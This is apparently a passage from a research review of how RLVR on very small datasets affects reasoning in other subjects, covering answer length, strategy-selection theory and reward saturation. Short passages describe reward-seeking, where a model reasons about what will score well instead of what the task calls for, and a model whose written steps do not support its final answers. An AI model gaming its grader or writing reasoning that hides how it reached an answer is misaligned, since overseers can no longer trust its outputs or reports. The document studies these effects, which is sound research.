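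The average answer got shorter in all eight cross-subject comparisons, but accuracy fell in only five. The correlation between percentage change in length and change in accuracy is about 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight data points.

In the history run, Shrestha and colleagues found that the average history answer grew from 207 to 361 tokens. Yet they write that the model learned to give very short answers to history questions, and they argue that direct answers suit a subject based on recall. Their sample answer, about the ancient city of Cahokia, restates the facts in two sentences and picks the right option.

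The measured increase in average length is hard to reconcile with the claim that training on history taught the model to be brief. Runaway completions could explain the discrepancy. If the model usually answered in two sentences but occasionally repeated a string instead of stopping, its typical answer would be short but its average length would be high. The average varied by 59 tokens between rounds over 281 questions, which implies that individual answers varied by about 1,000 tokens. Median lengths would help to test this explanation, but the paper gives only averages.

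### Eight problems that made a model briefer and better at science

Fatemi and colleagues report the clearest case of a very small dataset shortening a model's answers without making it worse at another subject. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with PPO for fewer than 60 steps on eight of the hardest problems in MATH. They tested it on mathematics and on MMLU-STEM, a set of 3,018 multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

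| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 81.0 | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 30.0 | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 (40 competition problems) | 70.6 | 69.4 | 7,847 | 2,936 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 | 53.1 | 2,597 | 821 |

The average answer length across the four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Accuracy slipped a little in mathematics, the trained subject, but rose by 12.5 points in science and engineering, where erosion would have lowered it. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MMLU-STEM also rose, from 50.7% to 58.1%, while its answers there shrank from 1,093 to 701 tokens.

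Part of the gain may come from format. The reward penalised answers that were not in a box, and a model that writes 2,600 tokens on a multiple-choice question may sometimes never choose an option. Fatemi and colleagues also selected saved versions of the model that combined short answers with reasonable accuracy, so their results may look somewhat better than results from a fixed stopping point.

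The more important difference from the coding run is that this model wrote long answers, so training could shorten them by cutting repeated checks rather than the steps a short answer would lose. Even after training, it wrote 1,965 tokens per MATH500 problem, nearly three times as many as Qwen2.5-3B wrote before any reinforcement learning.

### Experiments that control length directly

A stronger test of causation is to train a model to write shorter reasoning and then measure its accuracy in other subjects. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 113,000 mathematics problems. They penalised length only on problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, with the penalty rising from zero at the median length to a full point at the longest.

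Answers became shorter in every subject they tested, although all the training problems came from mathematics:

| Test subject | Change in length (%) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | −34.8 | −0.4 |
| General knowledge | −33.4 | +1.1 |
| Following instructions | −22.8 | +0.9 |
| Programming | −31.8 | +3.7 |
| Logic puzzles | −22.1 | −1.3 |

The programming gain overstates the improvement in reasoning, because about 18% of the model's programming answers exceeded the length limit before training and fit within it afterward. Even so, shortening answers by a fifth to a third did little harm outside mathematics.

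Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the coding run because its training tasks were also in programming. Li, Duo and colleagues trained a 309-billion-parameter model for 100 steps to solve coding tasks with tools more briefly. Its answers to AIME 2025 problems became 25% shorter, while accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.3%. On graduate-level science, answers became 44% shorter and accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Training on coding tasks can therefore shorten mathematical reasoning without making it much less accurate, at least in a model about a hundred times the size of Qwen2.5-3B.

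Other experiments with mathematics training had similar results. *SmartThinker* (2026) reports shorter and more accurate answers on general knowledge and programming tests for models of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found consistent shortening with little loss of accuracy in science, commonsense reasoning and code. In *ExpThink* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 38.8% to 44.2% on MMLU, the general knowledge test from which MMLU-Pro derives, and from 16.0% to 25.4% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, since the model started well below chance and probably just began to finish its answers.

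### When brevity does cost accuracy

Forcing a model to be brief regardless of the problem can reduce its accuracy. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared its own training method with a prompt that limited the length of reasoning. The prompt shortened answers in every subject and caused notable accuracy losses in science. The training method shortened answers in mathematics, while answers in code and science stayed the same length or grew longer, and accuracy in those two subjects was maintained.

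Results from *Length Value Model* (2026) roughly separate the effect of brevity from the effect of training, though only in mathematics. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.0% on AIME 2025 with answers of 6,595 tokens. A version trained by RLVR with a length penalty scored 51.3% with 5,599 tokens. When the researchers steered the original model towards shorter answers as it wrote, it scored 54.2% with 5,611 tokens. About 5.8 points of the loss under RLVR therefore also occurred without that training, because of the shorter answers or side effects of the steering. The remaining 3 points or so amount to about one problem out of 30.

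Whether shortening a model's answers lowers its accuracy depends on how long they were to begin with. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with length penalties of varying strength. In most settings, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

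To find out why, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. When answers were very short, the most common one was wrong more often, and in most of the settings they examined, the other answers varied widely, as if the model had not reasoned long enough to converge on one. When answers were very long, the most common one was correct more often, but individual answers differed from it more. They found the same rise and fall in code, but they tested each model only on the subject it had trained on.

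This curve would reconcile much of the evidence. The reasoning models in the length-control experiments start with thousands of tokens per answer, so a penalty can remove redundant text before it removes useful reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B started at 697 tokens on mathematics, and training on coding cut that to 328, which may be too few for competition problems. After mathematics training, the model scored 57.8% with 504 tokens, which shows that it could do well with somewhat less text than it started with, but not that 328 tokens would be enough.

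Extreme brevity clearly accompanies failure. When Li, Duo and colleagues applied their length penalty for too long, accuracy collapsed in every run, and the models gave wrong answers immediately with no reasoning. They attribute this to the penalty applying only to problems that a model solves every time, which lets the model avoid the penalty by failing quickly. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) likewise describes length penalties that come to dominate training while accuracy gradually falls. Both cases, though, involved an explicit reward for brevity, which Shrestha and colleagues' runs lacked.

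### Why shorter answers and lower scores can share a cause

Training can make answers both shorter and less accurate without one effect causing the other. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a model trained to replace its written reasoning with internal vectors fell from 46.1% to 25.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing. A version that replaced only some of the steps scored 42.3%. The paper attributes the damage to changes in how the network turns its internal states into words, which affect all its output. RLVR keeps the reasoning in ordinary text, so the comparison is limited, but the example shows that a change in the weights can harm general ability while shortening reasoning.

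Responses can also lose their reasoning without getting shorter. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Rewarding only the answer quickly shortened the responses, while adding a reward for format kept them about as long as the base model's. Both models ended up with similar accuracy. With the format reward, nearly every response contained Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer.

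Two simple tests could show how much of the coding run's 13.8-point loss comes from brevity. Researchers could limit the original model to about 330 tokens per mathematics problem and see whether its score drops to around 30%. They could also make the coding-trained model write more, for example by blocking the token that ends its reasoning, and see whether its score recovers. No one seems to have published results from either test on this model.

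Many models have become much briefer without losing accuracy elsewhere, which is evidence against brevity as a general cause of erosion. Brevity may still partly explain the erosion in the coding run, where answers that were already short became shorter. But two versions of the same model scored 22.5 points apart while both writing about 500 tokens per mathematics problem, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. Learning to go straight to an answer, or to treat a mathematics problem like a programming task, could cause a model both to write less and to make more mistakes.

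## How a few examples change which reasoning strategies a model prefers

A model can usually approach a problem in several ways. On a counting problem, it might derive a formula, list every case, or write a short program and guess its output. Reinforcement learning changes how often the model chooses each approach, and an approach it learns to favor on programming problems may carry over to mathematics problems that need a different one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of when such a change helps and when it hurts.

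### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Their theory divides every completion into two stages. Given a problem $x$, the model first picks a reasoning strategy $z$ from a fixed library, then writes an answer $y$ using that strategy. The probability of the completion is

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)$$

For each problem, some strategies are valid, meaning they can earn the reward. A model can lose accuracy by choosing valid strategies less often or by carrying them out less well. The main results concern how often the model chooses valid strategies.

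Training makes the strategies that are valid on the training problems more probable. How much this changes the model's choices on another problem depends on how similarly the model represents the two problems. The theory describes each problem by a vector of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and defines the feature overlap between a test problem $x'$ and a training problem $x_i$ as

$$c(x',x_i)=\frac{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

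Suppose training doubles the odds of choosing strategy A over strategy B on the training problem. If the overlap is 1, the odds double on the test problem too. If the overlap is 0.5, they rise by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The odds stay the same if the overlap is zero and fall if it is negative. With several training problems, the effects multiply.

Theorem 4.1 describes where this process ends if training goes on long enough. For each strategy, add up the overlaps of all the training problems on which it is valid. This sum is the strategy's support:

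$$s(z)=\sum_{i\,:\,z\text{ valid on }x_i} c(x',x_i)$$

On the test problem, the trained model uses only the strategies with the highest support, and it chooses among them in the same proportions as before training. The reward never covered this problem, so a strategy's support doesn't depend on whether it works there, and the model can drop every strategy that would have worked.

### An example with three strategies

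Suppose the base model chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2 on a test problem. Only B and C are valid for this problem, and the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly, so it succeeds half the time. The table shows the theorem's prediction after training on one or two problems, each with the same positive overlap with the test problem.

| Strategies the training problems accept | Support for A, B, C | Final probability of A, B, C | Success on the test problem |
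|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| One problem: A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.375 |
| One problem: only A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Two problems: A and B; B and C | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Two problems: only A; B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Two problems: A and B; only A | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Training on one problem that accepts strategies A and B eliminates C, which would have worked on the test problem. A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3, and only B works on the test problem, so the success rate falls to 0.375. If the training problem accepts only A, the model loses both B and C and always fails the test problem.

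A second training problem can reverse the drop in success. When A and B work on one problem and B and C work on another, B has the most support and success rises to 1. But a second problem can also lower success by breaking a tie in favour of a strategy that fails on the test problem, as in the last row.

A real run stops before reaching these end states. Suppose training on the problem that accepts only A has raised A's probability from 50% to 95%, while B and C have shrunk in proportion. The odds of A against the other two have risen from 1 to 19. Success on the test problem is then 5% if the overlap is 1, 19% if it is 0.5, and 43% if it is 0.1. With a small overlap, the model can learn to solve its training problem almost every time before it loses much accuracy on other problems.

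### Applying the theorem to very small datasets

The theorem covers any number of training problems, but Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments on about 48,000, so applying it to one or fifty problems is an inference.

A tiny dataset could cause erosion because, with fewer problems, training is less likely to reward a strategy that another subject needs. Training on fifty programming problems, for example, might reward going straight to a plausible piece of code and never reward a line-by-line derivation. The model would then write fewer derivations on any mathematics problem that overlaps with the programming ones. This could explain why Shrestha and colleagues' model got worse at mathematics after its coding run, and why two versions of that model scored so differently with answers of about the same length. But this remains a guess, because Shrestha and colleagues did not sort the answers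 by strategy.

A tiny dataset can also be harmless under the same theorem. If a single training problem has many valid strategies, training favors them all equally, and the model keeps using most of its strategies. With a thousand problems, fewer strategies tie, so training may favor just one. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that erosion must shrink as the dataset grows. Erosion depends on which strategies solve the training problems and how much those strategies overlap with the ones that solve the test problems.

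### Two models with the same training and different losses

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on the same mathematics problems. They used GRPO for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 completions per problem. Each model trained on each problem about twice on average, compared with about 20 times in Shrestha and colleagues' physics run.

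Both models improved on MATH500, Qwen from 75.5% to 87.4% and Gemma from 80.9% to 82.9%. Of 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and declined on six, while Gemma improved on four and declined on ten. Their scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14. Some of these changes are tiny, but on the six tests below both models' scores changed by more than two points.

| Test | Qwen before and after (%) | Gemma before and after (%) |
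|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Science | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |

The theory is consistent with such a contrast, because two models may represent the same problems differently and start with different preferences. The starting scores could explain part of it more simply. On ACPBench, Qwen started 15 points behind Gemma and both finished near 65%, so Qwen, a base model, may just have caught up with Gemma, which was already instruction-tuned. That doesn't explain the results on ToolUse or Science, where the gap widened.

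Some losses don't look like a poor choice of reasoning strategy. In one ToolUse task, the model had to find facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model made a single correct tool call. The trained version made the same call but didn't stop there. It asked for the tool's output, invented further exchanges and repeated the call, and the grader marked it wrong. "Strategy" could be defined broadly enough to include this failure, but then the theory would explain almost anything.

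The main weakness of the evidence is that Cheng and colleagues did not measure feature overlaps and use them to predict which scores would fall. They describe the pattern of gains and losses as compatible with the theory, but the theory could fit nearly any pattern, given suitable assumptions about which features overlap and which strategies are valid. A stronger test would estimate the overlaps and predict the losses before training.

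### Counting strategies before and after training

The evidence that strategies changed comes from an analysis of the Qwen model. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the mathematics-trained version for each of 240 questions in mathematics, programming and science. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy in each response. It then grouped the descriptions by strategy, with no information about which model had written each response or whether the response was correct. A second model checked the descriptions and the groups.

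Two responses counted as using different strategies if they represented the problem differently or relied on a different main idea. Differences in notation did not count, nor did working by hand instead of in code. If researchers had applied this method to the coding run, it would have missed a switch from algebra on paper to the same algebra in Python.

The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 0.38 to 0.78, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. The number fell in all six benchmarks, and the largest drops were in programming, although all the training problems were mathematical. This is the most direct evidence that training on one subject can narrow a model's choice of strategies in another.

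In one programming question, the model had to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 used binary search.

A model that stops using poor strategies becomes narrower but also better. Binary search is a good strategy for this question, and the trained model's average scores rose on two of the three programming tests. The theory predicts that narrowing will erode reasoning only when the model drops a strategy it needs.

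Such a loss occurred in a version of Qwen trained on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. One programming question required the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Sorting the list first avoids going through about five billion pairs. The base model solved this question in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs used sorting. The trained version failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote ran out of time. It solved another question, about switching on lamps, 74 times, while the base model never did. Across the 377 questions in the test, the trained version never solved 22 that the base model had solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the base model never had. Training still raised the average success rate from 19.7% to 31.6%.

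In 487 of its 3,840 responses (12.7%), the mathematics-trained model used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Most of these strategies may not be new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, the chance of missing it in 16 samples is $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%. Training could have made such a strategy common enough to show up.

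### Where the assumptions may fail

The proof assumes that the training problems' feature vectors are orthogonal (at right angles), so training on one problem doesn't affect the model's choices on another. This is unrealistic for fifty programming problems that share a subject and a prompt. Cheng and colleagues say that the analysis extends to linearly independent features, where no problem's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

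That weaker condition is more plausible for tiny datasets than for the paper's own experiments. Models of this size represent each token with a vector of a few thousand numbers. If the feature vectors are about that long, those for a hundred problems can be linearly independent, but those for 48,000 cannot. The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas reinforcement learning usually updates the whole network and can change how it represents every problem.

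The theorem also assumes a KL penalty whose weight approaches zero without reaching it. A small penalty preserves the old ratios among the surviving strategies. Without any penalty, which is how Shrestha and colleagues trained, the model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

In the three-strategy example, if A is the model's favourite on the training problem that accepts A and B, training without a penalty leads the model to use only A. Success on the test problem then falls to 0 instead of 0.375. If B is the favourite, success rises to 1. Removing the penalty makes the outcome more extreme in either direction. Reaching these extremes could take a very long run, however, because the updates shrink as the model approaches a perfect score on its training problem.

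To turn these choices into scores, the theory also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the test problem. It therefore can't account for erosion that would occur if, for example, the coding run made the model worse at arithmetic.

The assumption that a model has a fixed library of strategies is also open to dispute. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that reinforcement learning improves results on unfamiliar tasks because the model learns to recombine familiar steps. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used an artificial rewriting system, where they knew exactly what the model had learned in pretraining. They concluded that reinforcement learning can build new strategies out of simpler skills. If so, a list of strategies drawn up before training would miss some of those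 behind the gains. The explanation of the losses would be less affected, since a model can stop using an old strategy whether or not it also builds new ones.

### When valid strategies differ in quality

An earlier theory reaches a harsher conclusion. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, also separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out, but they assume that each strategy has a fixed success rate throughout training. For a question $q$, the best possible policy chooses strategy $r$ with probability

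$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid q)\,e^{p(r)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $p(r)$ is the strategy's success rate, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.001, which Chen and colleagues call typical, a strategy that succeeds 80% of the time becomes more likely relative to one that succeeds 79% of the time by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is only 1.28. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of the most successful strategy approaches 1.

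Cheng and colleagues also let the model improve at carrying out strategies. Every valid strategy then approaches a 100% success rate on the training problems, so none has an advantage and the model keeps its old preferences among them. Which account better describes training on a tiny dataset probably depends on how long the run lasts. Early in training, some strategies still work better than others, but after thousands of attempts at the same problem, the model may carry out several of them perfectly.

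Training can be slow to favour the best strategy. In this theory, the push towards a strategy is proportional to its current probability multiplied by how far its success rate exceeds the model's average. Suppose a model uses a mediocre strategy 70% of the time with 60% success, a poor one 25% of the time with 20% success, and an excellent one 5% of the time with 90% success. Its average success is 51.5%. The push towards the mediocre strategy is 0.7 × 0.085, or about 0.06, which is about three times the push towards the excellent one. At first, training therefore strengthens the mediocre strategy most. Chen and colleagues prove that this stage can last extremely long when the best strategy is rare. A short run on a few problems could end during this stage, leaving the model more likely to use the mediocre strategy than it was before training.

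Their experiments support the basic idea. They trained models with PPO on number puzzles, long sums and problems modelled on MATH, and found that the models shifted towards the more successful strategies. To check how well a model carried out a strategy, they gave it the opening of a base-model response that used the strategy and let it finish. The success rates of individual strategies hardly changed on the number puzzles, so most of the improvement came from choosing better strategies. The rates were less stable on other tasks.

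The same technique could show why the coding run made the model worse at mathematics. Researchers could have the coding-trained model continue from the first lines of the base model's mathematics solutions. If it finished them as well as the base model does, it would still have the ability to carry out those solutions but be choosing worse strategies on its own. A worse result would mean that training had damaged that ability.

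Chen and colleagues' theory shows how training can narrow a model's choice of reasoning strategies on the questions it trains on. It doesn't cover other subjects, so predicting effects there requires an additional mechanism, such as feature overlap.

### Why varied training favours general strategies

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as selection among traits, which can be anything from a reasoning strategy to a verbal habit. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a trait's average level into two parts. The selection part depends on how strongly the trait is associated with success, and the transmission part covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

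The paper tracked internal features of a model during 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A feature that initially correlated with correct answers became more common, and one that correlated with wrong answers became rarer. The initial correlations predicted the direction of these changes, but not their size or exact course.

A trait can spread this way without causing success. A habit such as skipping steps may happen to accompany correct answers on one training problem, but across thousands of varied problems it would help on some and hurt on others, so the pressures for and against it would partly cancel. This suggests another way very small datasets could teach habits that fail elsewhere, although the experiment did not vary the number of problems.

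Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study what happens as training becomes more diverse. Its example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well instead of what the task calls for. Reward-seeking can increase reward in any environment with a grader. In the toy model, it can start out rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough.

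The sum of overlaps in Theorem 4.1 leads to a similar result. Suppose there are ten kinds of training problem, each with a shortcut that works only on that kind, and one general method that works on all ten. If a test problem overlaps equally with all ten kinds, the general method has ten times the support of any shortcut, so the trained model prefers it, however rarely the base model used it. With only one kind of training problem, the general method and the shortcut have equal support, so the trained model keeps the base model's preference, even if that is for the shortcut.

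A general strategy isn't always a desirable one, however. Varied training may strengthen reward-seeking along with sound methods such as careful derivation.

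## What happens after the model has solved its few training problems

A model that trains on very few problems may soon solve nearly all of them. The reward then stops rising, which is called reward saturation, but training can continue for hundreds of steps. Those steps could harm the model's other abilities in two ways. The parts of the objective that don't depend on the reward keep updating the model, and the model may have memorized its few answers instead of learning to reason towards them.

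### How the advantage reaches zero

Fatemi and colleagues rewrite the GRPO advantage in a form that shows what happens at saturation. If $k$ of the $G$ completions to a problem are correct, then

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

With seven of eight completions correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. When all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so training software adds a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) notes in explaining why GRPO stalls.

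Once the model has solved its training problems, only the other terms in the loss, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, can change it. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each update. With Wang and colleagues' settings, it removes one part in 100 million per update, which is negligible even over thousands of updates.

### Two runs in which the reward stopped teaching

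Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train their 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on four olympiad problems that it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero, yet the model's completions soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Under PPO, where wrong answers earned a negative reward, training on unsolvable problems had made the same model's completions longer.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the completions shrank because short ones incur a smaller KL penalty. This can't be the whole explanation. The model is identical to its reference at the start of training, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero at every length, and something else must have changed the model first. Rounding errors are one possible cause, because the Adam optimiser scales up very small gradients and can turn numerical noise into sizeable steps. They did not test this, and if the collapse does depend on rounding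 errors, it may not occur in other training software.

The second demonstration used GRPO to train a model on eight easy problems from MATH. Once the model solved all eight every time, the reward-based part of the loss dropped to zero and progress stalled. Another GRPO run used eight of the hardest MATH problems. In the first half, answers became shorter while scores on three mathematics tests held steady or rose. In the second half, both length and accuracy fluctuated. These GRPO results show that training can become unstable, but they cover only mathematics, so they don't measure erosion in other domains.

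This mechanism also needs a KL penalty to cause damage, and Shrestha and colleagues trained without one. In their setup, a batch in which all attempts at each problem received the same reward would have left the model almost unchanged. The 13.8-point loss in mathematics must therefore have come from updates made while some attempts at the coding problems still failed.

### Updates from the last few failures

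Such updates can continue long after a run looks finished. Suppose a model solves each training problem 99% of the time, and each batch has ten completions for each of ten problems, roughly as in the coding run. The chance that all 100 completions are correct is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of batches still contain a failure and change the model, though only weakly under Dr. GRPO.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines the effect of updates on mostly solved problems using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, since the chance of 256 failures is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256 and can only concentrate the model's probability on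 the approaches it already prefers.

The paper found that most updates in ordinary RLVR with eight completions per problem are of this kind. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. A very small dataset could reach this stage sooner because it has few unsolved problems to learn from. But the losses the paper found are in how many problems the model can ever solve, and average accuracy can rise at the same time.

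### How fast eight problems saturate

Rahman and colleagues measured how long models take to saturate and what they learn before they do. They trained models on sets of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems in mathematics and science. For graph puzzles, the largest sets were smaller. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, then sampled across levels of difficulty. The Qwen and Llama models therefore trained on different problems, but ones that were similarly difficult for each model.

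Every run lasted 496 updates, with a small KL penalty and no entropy bonus. The saturation step is the first at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in that run. The table shows the results for runs with eight training problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured from the start of training to saturation. SCP-Hard is a set of 50 hard science questions.

| Training subject | Model | Saturation step | Gain in trained domain | Gain in another domain |
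|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | MATH500 +29.7 | SCP-Hard +10.5 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | MATH500 +32.1 | SCP-Hard +7.0 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | MATH500 +10.8 | SCP-Hard +3.9 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | SCP-Hard +14.5 | MATH500 +25.3 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | SCP-Hard +6.4 | MATH500 +32.3 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | SCP-Hard +1.8 | MATH500 +7.3 |
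| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | Largest Island +19.8 | MATH500 +21.0 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | Largest Island +1.8 | MATH500 +9.1 |

On mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model saturated after about 3,500 attempts at each problem, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed about 19,300. Rahman and colleagues conclude that taking longer to saturate lets a model learn reasoning that transfers, and that a model that saturates quickly has mostly memorised its answers.

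The contrast between Qwen and Llama fits this account, but the one between the two small Qwen models fits it poorly. When trained on mathematics, the general Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much sooner than the mathematical version, yet it gained more on three of the four science tests in the paper's detailed results. The mathematical version gained more only on SCP-Hard.

Starting scores also complicate the comparison. Both Llama models had been instruction-tuned, but the Qwen models had not, so better formatting may explain more of the gains in Qwen than in Llama. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the general Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.2% of MATH500 before training.

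The detailed results also differ from the summary in places. For the general Qwen model trained on mathematics, the gain on MATH500 is 42.6 points in the detailed results but 32.1 in the summary. If the larger number is right, training on eight mathematics problems raised the model's MATH500 score by about 10 points more than training on eight science problems did, whereas the summary shows almost no difference.

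### Weak transfer in the Llama model

The fast-saturating Llama model improved slightly on most benchmarks outside mathematics. In the detailed results, it gained 2.0 points on SCP-Hard (one question out of 50) rather than 3.9. It also gained 2.4 points on the college-level science questions in MMLU-Pro and 4.8 on Science Bench, a set of 692 college science problems. But its score on GPQA-Diamond fell by 4.3 points, and its best score later in the run was still 2.4 points below where it started.

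Scores on the four science tests rose by 1.2 points on average, which is weak transfer rather than general erosion. The drop on GPQA-Diamond may reflect erosion on that test, but it could easily be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

### What changes with more problems

Dataset size mattered less before saturation than after. Rahman and colleagues compared each eight-problem run with a run on the largest available dataset, at the step where the eight-problem run saturated. By then, the larger dataset had no significant advantage in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject.

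Models trained on the larger dataset scored lower on some tests outside mathematics. After the same number of training steps, the two small Qwen models scored about 11 points lower on MMLU-Pro's science questions when trained on 2,048 mathematics problems than when trained on eight. More problems from one subject therefore don't necessarily protect other abilities, at least early in training.

Over the full runs, the benefit of extra data depended on the model and the subject. The Qwen models' mathematics scores were nearly the same at every dataset size, while the Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially. In science, all sizes produced similar gains at first, but larger sets produced greater gains after saturation. Larger sets also helped both model families on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

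### Do the written steps support the answer?

To test for memorisation, Rahman and colleagues measured reasoning faithfulness, or how well the written steps support the final answer. At selected points in training, they sampled 16 completions for each of eight training problems. They used OpenAI's o3 model to label each completion aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. A completion with a wrong answer still counted as aligned if its reasoning led to that answer.

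In mathematics, far fewer of the Llama model's correct completions were aligned than of the Qwen models'. Llama often gave the right answer after steps that did not lead to it. RLVR could teach this because all correct completions to a problem end in the same answer, but the reasoning before it varies. The updates therefore reinforce the answer more consistently than any particular derivation. With enough repetition, a model might learn to recognise the problem and give the answer, whatever reasoning it writes in between.

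A separate experiment with wrong answer keys supports this reading. Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers to 2,048 problems with the model's most common wrong answer to each. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong answers as with correct ones. Its test scores were worse once half the answers were wrong, whereas the Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. However, the model already tended to give these wrong answers, so they were easier to learn than arbitrary ones would have been.

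Memorising eight answers need not harm anything else, but it would cause erosion if the model also learned to disregard its reasoning on other problems. The faithfulness scores don't measure whether that happened, because they come from completions to the training problems.

Faithfulness also predicts generalisation imperfectly. In science, most of every model's correct completions were aligned, yet Llama saturated at step 61 and gained only 1.8 points on SCP-Hard. On graph puzzles, Llama and Qwen had similar shares of aligned completions. Rahman and colleagues therefore combine faithfulness with diversity by counting only the variety among faithful completions. On this measure, the model that generalised best scored highest in all three subjects. This is suggestive but not a strong test of prediction, because there are so few models and the measure combines two others.

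Another language model, GPT-4o, judged diversity by sorting the 16 completions into $K$ groups with similar reasoning. If $p_i$ is the share of completions in group $i$, the score is

$$\text{Div}=\frac{N_{\text{eff}}-1}{K-1},\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

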